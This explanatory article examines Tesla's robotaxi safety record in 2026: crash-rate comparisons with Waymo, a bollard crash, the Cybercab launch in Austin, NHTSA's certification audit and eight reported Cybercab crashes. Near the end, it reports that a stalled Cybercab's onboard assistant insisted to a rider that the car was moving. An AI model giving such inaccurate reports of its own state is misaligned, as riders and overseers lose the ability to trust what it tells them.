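Other differences favour Tesla. It chooses where its cars operate, and it can send remote help when they get stuck. The average for human drivers includes people driving drunk or exhausted, in old cars with worn brakes, and in storms. Whether a robotaxi should have to beat that average or a sober, attentive driver depends partly on what the public will accept.

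According to Particle News, Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), about eight times the distance it gives for the average driver. Researchers dispute the comparison because the two figures are based on different ways of counting crashes and because owners use the software more on highways, which are safer. Those miles are also weak evidence of Robotaxi's safety, since an owner in the driver's seat can prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

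The best way around the reporting problem is to compare only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that deploy an airbag or send someone to hospital. By September, Tesla's driverless cars had been in too few such crashes to give a useful rate.

### Comparison with Waymo

Waymo has enough mileage for such comparisons. It had driven 220 million miles without a person at the wheel by March 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive. That was about 580 times Tesla's total in July and about 110 times its total at the end of September. Electrek gave a lower figure of 200 million in September, perhaps because it rounded the number or used a different count, but that is still about 100 times Tesla's September total.

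Driving more miles makes a company's safety easier to measure, though it doesn't make the cars safer. Waymo's 220 million miles are enough to estimate how often its cars are involved in injuries, and nearly enough to draw conclusions from the number of deaths. Tesla's record in July was too short to show whether its cars' driving was excellent or mediocre.

Tesla's lower count of crash reports does not show that its cars crashed less often than Waymo's, because Tesla had far fewer cars. For June, Alvarez listed two reports for Tesla and 46 monthly reports for Waymo, plus 22 reports of more serious crashes that Waymo submitted in July. Waymo had nearly 3,900 cars, so it filed roughly one report for every 57 to 85 cars, depending on whether those 22 are included. Tesla had 42 cars on the Texas register in late May, or one report for every 21 cars, and probably not all of them were on the road.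 Two reports are too few to show that Tesla's cars crashed more often.

By autumn, the mileage gap between Tesla and Waymo had narrowed. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's taxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's during one week in October. Nationwide, Waymo was still driving seven times as far as Tesla each week. At its October pace, Tesla will soon have enough mileage for firmer conclusions about common, minor crashes, if it says which miles it is counting. The Cybercab will need separate figures. It had eight crashes in about its first two months of service, according to Loynds.

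### What the bollard crash adds

The crash barely changes the statistics. If it is not already among the 24 that Motorhead counted, including it would change the rate from one crash per 83,000 miles to one per 80,000. A rate can't be calculated from the video, because people post clips of rides that go wrong and nobody knows how many uneventful rides the same passengers took.

The crash does not clearly disprove Elluswamy's claim either. It may have happened after the call, and a slow collision with plastic posts would not be "notable" under a definition based on injury. If it happened before 22 July, it would be another case of a moving Tesla hitting something during the 380,000 miles.

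The video is more useful as evidence of a type of error. A count of contacts gives equal weight to another driver backing into a parked Tesla and a Tesla turning into a space reserved for pedestrians. The second deserves more attention even when it causes no harm, because someone could have been standing there. It may also recur, since Tesla's taxis share their software and others in the fleet could make the same mistake at similar corners until the company corrects it.

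## What the crash was taken to mean for the Cybercab, and what followed

When the bollard video appeared, Tesla was about to add the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, to its Austin service. Several news outlets treated the crash as a warning about the new car. The Cybercab began carrying paying riders 17 days later, and by mid-November federal data listed eight crashes involving the model.

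### The Cybercab in mid-August 2026

In July 2026, Tesla announced that employees would soon ride in Cybercabs at its Texas factory and released a clip of a gold Cybercab driving itself across a lot there. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story* that several outlets had wrongly reported the rides as already under way. When Carscoops covered the bollard crash in August, it reported that Tesla had since completed a trial with employees on private roads and would add the Cybercab to its Texas fleet later that month.

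Reports conflict on whether the Cybercab had already driven on public roads. On 30 June, the Chinese technology outlet 数字尾巴 reported that Tesla had begun testing the production version, without manual controls, on public roads in Austin (*特斯拉无方向盘自动驾驶出租车奥斯汀路测*, 2026). But in August TechRadar wrote that public-road trials could start that month.

Both reports can be right if they describe different stages of testing. TechRadar relied on a report in The Next Web that Tesla employees would be the first to test the car on public roads. That probably meant employees riding as passengers, as they had on private roads. The June tests would then have been engineering drives, which carmakers usually do before anyone uses a car as a taxi. 数字尾巴 did not give a source or the number of cars, so it is unclear how much testing Tesla had done by August.

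Popa thought a federal rule change two days before Tesla's July announcement mattered more than the employee rides, because it would clear the way for a car without a steering wheel. This was probably the Department of Transportation's plan to stop requiring brake pedals in autonomous vehicles. If so, the rule had not yet changed, since Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, still described the plan as a proposal in September. NHTSA said the same week that it was working on eight sets of changes to its standards, including those for brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. The existing standards remained in force until it finished, so the Cybercab reached the public under the old rules.

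### The argument in the press

TechRadar, Carscoops, Electrek and Motor1 connected the bollard crash with the coming Cybercab launch. They argued that the software that had driven a Model Y into a closed corner would soon drive a car with no manual controls.

TechRadar concluded that Tesla had "plenty of work to do" to justify its safety claims and give people confidence in the Cybercab. Carscoops predicted that Tesla would use members of the public as "test dummies", but acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether the Cybercab would drive better than a Model Y.

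The argument depends on how similarly the two cars drive and on what a steering wheel would have added.

### What the two cars share

Both cars rely on cameras without lidar and run versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, though no outlet reported whether the versions were identical. TechRadar noted that Tesla's cars use a navigation map but, unlike Waymo's, no high-definition map made by the company itself.

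Carscoops reported that the Cybercab has more memory than the Model Y and an upgraded version of AI4, Tesla's in-car computer. A more powerful computer can run a larger neural network, which might interpret an unusual street corner better. The two cars' bodies also differ, so if the Model Y hit the posts because its software misjudged the gap, the Cybercab would not necessarily make the same error.

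TechRadar suspected that the crash had more to do with mapping than with sensors. If that is right, the Cybercab's better computer would help only if it could detect from the paint and posts that the corner was closed. The August articles were reasonable on this point, because a Cybercab approaching the same corner that month could well have turned into it too.

Shared software also has an advantage, because if Tesla corrected the error after the Model Y crash, it could install the correction in both cars. Tesla has not said whether it did.

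### What the missing controls change

The Cybercab's lack of controls would have made little difference to the passenger in the bollard video. Fortune (2026) noted that a passenger could not take over driving in a Cybercab, but Tesla did not expect riders in its driverless Model Ys to take over either. A frightened rider in a Model Y could at least try to reach the wheel or the brake, which might help in an emergency or make things worse. In either car, riders can speak to a remote employee or end the trip.

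The lack of controls matters more to Tesla than to its riders. Tesla put safety monitors behind the wheel for highway trips in 2025, but it cannot do that in a production Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. For testing, the company fits temporary controls. The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* describes cars in the Detroit area in November 2026 with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers.

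The biggest difference is in recovering a stuck car. If remote help fails, a first responder or a Tesla field employee has to move it. They can drive a Model Y from the driver's seat, but for a Cybercab they would need a remote operator to drive while they watched from outside, a set of controls to attach, or a tow truck.

NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls, which does not rule out portable ones. It is unclear whether Tesla's field staff in Austin carry them, or whether police and firefighters could use them. Police can at least talk to Tesla through the car. Motorhead links to a video of an Austin officer speaking with a Cybercab's remote operator. But speaking to the operator would not help if the car had lost its data connection or if its software prevented the operator from taking control.

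An employee could have backed a Model Y out of the corner in the bollard video while someone held up traffic. A Cybercab has no driver controls, so it would probably have needed a remote operator to steer it between the posts using camera images sent over a data link. The lack of controls therefore makes Tesla more dependent on remote operators, who have already hit a fence, a tree stump and a parked SUV while moving stuck cars. This dependence is a better reason for concern than the rider's inability to steer, but neither TechRadar nor Carscoops raised it.

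Recovery is also one of the few parts of the service where the city has a role. Texas authorises companies to run driverless vehicles without approving each model, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026), and Austin's role is largely limited to coordination and emergency preparedness.

### The launch on 3 September

Tesla opened the Cybercab service on 3 September 2026 in limited areas of Austin. DaSilva (2026) noted in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that the launch was unusually quiet for the company. Ashok Elluswamy said anyone could use the service.

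Stanciuc wrote the next day that Tesla had not said when it would start charging fares, but other evidence suggests Tesla charged from the start or very soon afterwards. Axios reported on 4 September that the cars were carrying paying passengers, and NHTSA called the launch a "commercial deployment". By 14 September a rider had described paying $20 for a trip.

Press reports also differ on the size of the fleet. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) reported about 1,000 Cybercabs in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened the agency's audit, gives the same number, but as an estimate of how many vehicles the audit covers. It also says that Tesla started with "a small number" of cars in Austin and planned to add vehicles and locations gradually.

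### NHTSA's audit of the safety certification

NHTSA opened the audit, AQ26002, on the day of the launch and announced it the next day. It concerns the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the rules for how cars sold in the United States must be equipped and perform.

No US agency approves a new model before it goes on the road. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. Tesla could therefore begin service while NHTSA still had questions about whether the car was legal. In Europe, a vehicle needs approval before it can carry passengers.

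Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab met all "applicable" standards, and the dispute is mainly over which standards apply. The standards generally require a car to have a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. According to DaSilva, Tesla's position is that the rules on manual controls do not cover an autonomous car. NHTSA is examining the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards did not apply.

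DaSilva's article describes Tesla as insisting that the car is "exempt", but an exemption is a formal permission from NHTSA to sell or operate vehicles that do not meet a standard, and Tesla has not announced one. Exemptions normally cover only a small number of vehicles a year. If a company instead considers a standard inapplicable, it needs no permission and faces no limit on numbers unless NHTSA disagrees. This is a large advantage for a company that plans a national rollout.

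The closest precedent is Zoox, which also certified a purpose-built vehicle itself. According to ABC News, NHTSA began a similar review in 2022, then closed it in 2025 and gave Zoox a temporary exemption. The audit of the Cybercab could end the same way, but a limit on the number of cars would be a more serious obstacle to Tesla's plans.

The new standards may also arrive before the audit ends. In September, NHTSA expected to finish its revisions "in the coming months". It could still ask afterwards whether Tesla had correctly certified the cars it built under the old rules. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) observed that Tesla and the Trump administration both want fewer barriers to autonomous vehicles but may disagree about how quickly Tesla can proceed.

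No result has become public, so the audit appears to be still open. The investigation has not stopped the service. Tesla at first ended Cybercab rides in Austin at 11 p.m., according to Loynds, but later began offering robotaxi rides 24 hours a day in all its cities.

The audit was not a response to the bollard video, and Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026) reported that no crash had prompted it. The audit concerns the vehicle's equipment and Tesla's paperwork, so even a favourable result would not show that the software can recognise a closed corner. NHTSA's separate review of alleged speeding in school zones, DP26010, does concern how the Cybercab drives.

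### The eight reported crashes

Loynds, summarising Electrek's analysis of federal data, reported in November that four driverless Cybercabs had crashed in Austin. Four more had crashed with a person supervising, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. The supervised cars had steering wheels and brake pedals.

The table matches each detail to a city where possible. Loynds did not say which city the 53 mph collision happened in, but Philadelphia is the most likely because the other details seem to belong to other cities.

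| Place | Person supervising | Speed | What happened | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | No | 5 mph | Hit a pothole | No confirmed injury |
| Austin | No | Not stated | Another car hit it in a parking lot | No confirmed injury |
| Austin | No | Not stated | Another vehicle hit it from behind in traffic | No confirmed injury |
| Austin | No | 3 mph | Crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb | No confirmed injury |
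| Austin | Yes | Accounts conflict | Not stated | Probably a minor injury involving a hospital |
| Lehi | Yes | 11 mph | Hit an SUV | Nobody taken to hospital |
| Tampa | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Property damage |
| Philadelphia (probably) | Yes | 53 mph | Collided with a passenger car | Listed as unknown |

The accounts disagree about the injuries. Loynds wrote that a 5 mph crash in Austin had caused a minor injury that involved a hospital, but did not say whether the car was driverless. The Turkish technology site Webtekno reported in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* that both injury crashes had happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, and that the driverless cars had not exceeded about 8 km/h (5 mph) in any of their four crashes.

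Two other sources support Webtekno. Motorhead counted Tesla's driverless crashes through September and found only one with an injury that required hospitalisation. That was almost certainly the September crash of a Model Y in Dallas, reported in filing 13781-17015, which The Machine Record reproduces. If a driverless Cybercab had also been in a crash that sent someone to hospital in that period, Motorhead would have counted two.

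So the person hurt in Austin was probably in the supervised Cybercab, and Loynds may have given the wrong speed, possibly by confusing two pothole crashes in the data, a Cybercab's in Austin at 5 mph and the Model Y's in Dallas at about 29 mph. The second injury Webtekno reported may have been in Lehi, since Loynds wrote only that nobody there went to hospital.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, reported on 7 October that a Cybercab had lost the whole door panel on the driver's side and that nobody knew who was at fault. Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis in Philadelphia, so a person was presumably supervising that car too. This could be the Philadelphia crash in the federal data or a later one.

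Headlines reported eight Cybercab crashes in two months, but the period was probably different. Loynds reported more than 40 Tesla robotaxi incidents, which fits Motorhead's total of 43 through the end of September. If both used the same data, the four crashes involving driverless Cybercabs happened within about four weeks of the launch, or in tests before it. Tesla has not published separate mileage for the Cybercab, so there is no way to tell whether four crashes is a lot.

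### Resemblance to the bollard crash

The crash on the sidewalk most resembles the one in the video. In both, a slow-moving Tesla with nobody at the wheel drove over part of the street meant for pedestrians. Either crash could have happened because the software misjudged where it was allowed to drive. Tesla reported that a remote operator was driving in five crashes, and the sidewalk crash was not one of them, so the software was probably in control.

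But the description is very short. The car may have been leaving a parking lot, where it would have had to cross the sidewalk anyway, and narrowly missed the ramp. Nothing in the description suggests that the car stopped for an obstacle and then drove into it, which was the most troubling part of the bollard crash.

The pothole incident is a weaker match because the software either failed to detect a hazard in the road or treated it as safe to drive over, and human drivers make both mistakes. The descriptions of the two crashes in which another vehicle hit the Cybercab do not suggest that it misread the street.

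The four supervised crashes have little bearing on the comparison. At least two involved other vehicles, and it is unclear from the accounts whether the software or the person was steering at impact. The crashes may be better evidence about the risks of testing at higher speeds than about closed corners.

### Riders' complaints about routes and stuck cars

Some of the Cybercab's problems never appear in crash data. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) described a ride from a supermarket to the Domain, a shopping district also in north Austin. The quick route is a highway, which Tesla's driverless cars do not use. Riders believe the cars also avoid crossing railway tracks at ground level. The car drove far south beside a commuter rail line until it reached a bridge over the tracks in East Austin.

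The detour was a different kind of failure from the one at the bollards, where the car entered a space it should have avoided. On the detour, the car seems to have followed its restrictions correctly, but this made the rider's trip longer. Tesla's app had shown an estimated price but no estimated journey time, so the rider could not have known in advance how long the trip would take.

Potter wrote in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* that the first Cybercab the British broadcaster ordered in Texas stopped around the corner from the pickup point and stayed there, while its onboard assistant insisted that it was moving. A Tesla representative told Clarkson to cancel and order another. The replacement kept driving after it reached the destination. Potter does not explain why the first car stopped or how Tesla recovered it.

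### Whether the August warnings were right

The warning about shared software has some support. The Cybercab has had the same kinds of problem as the Model Y: one drove across a sidewalk, and at least one stopped on the way to a customer and did not continue. But none of the eight crash descriptions mentions posts, a barrier or a closed lane, and one sidewalk crash is not enough to show that the cars share a particular fault.

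There is less evidence for the warning about missing controls. Nothing indicates that a rider with a steering wheel could have prevented any of the four driverless crashes, and in two of them another vehicle hit the Cybercab. A better test would be how long Tesla takes to move stuck Cybercabs compared with stuck Model Ys, and how often it needs a tow truck. Tesla has published neither figure.
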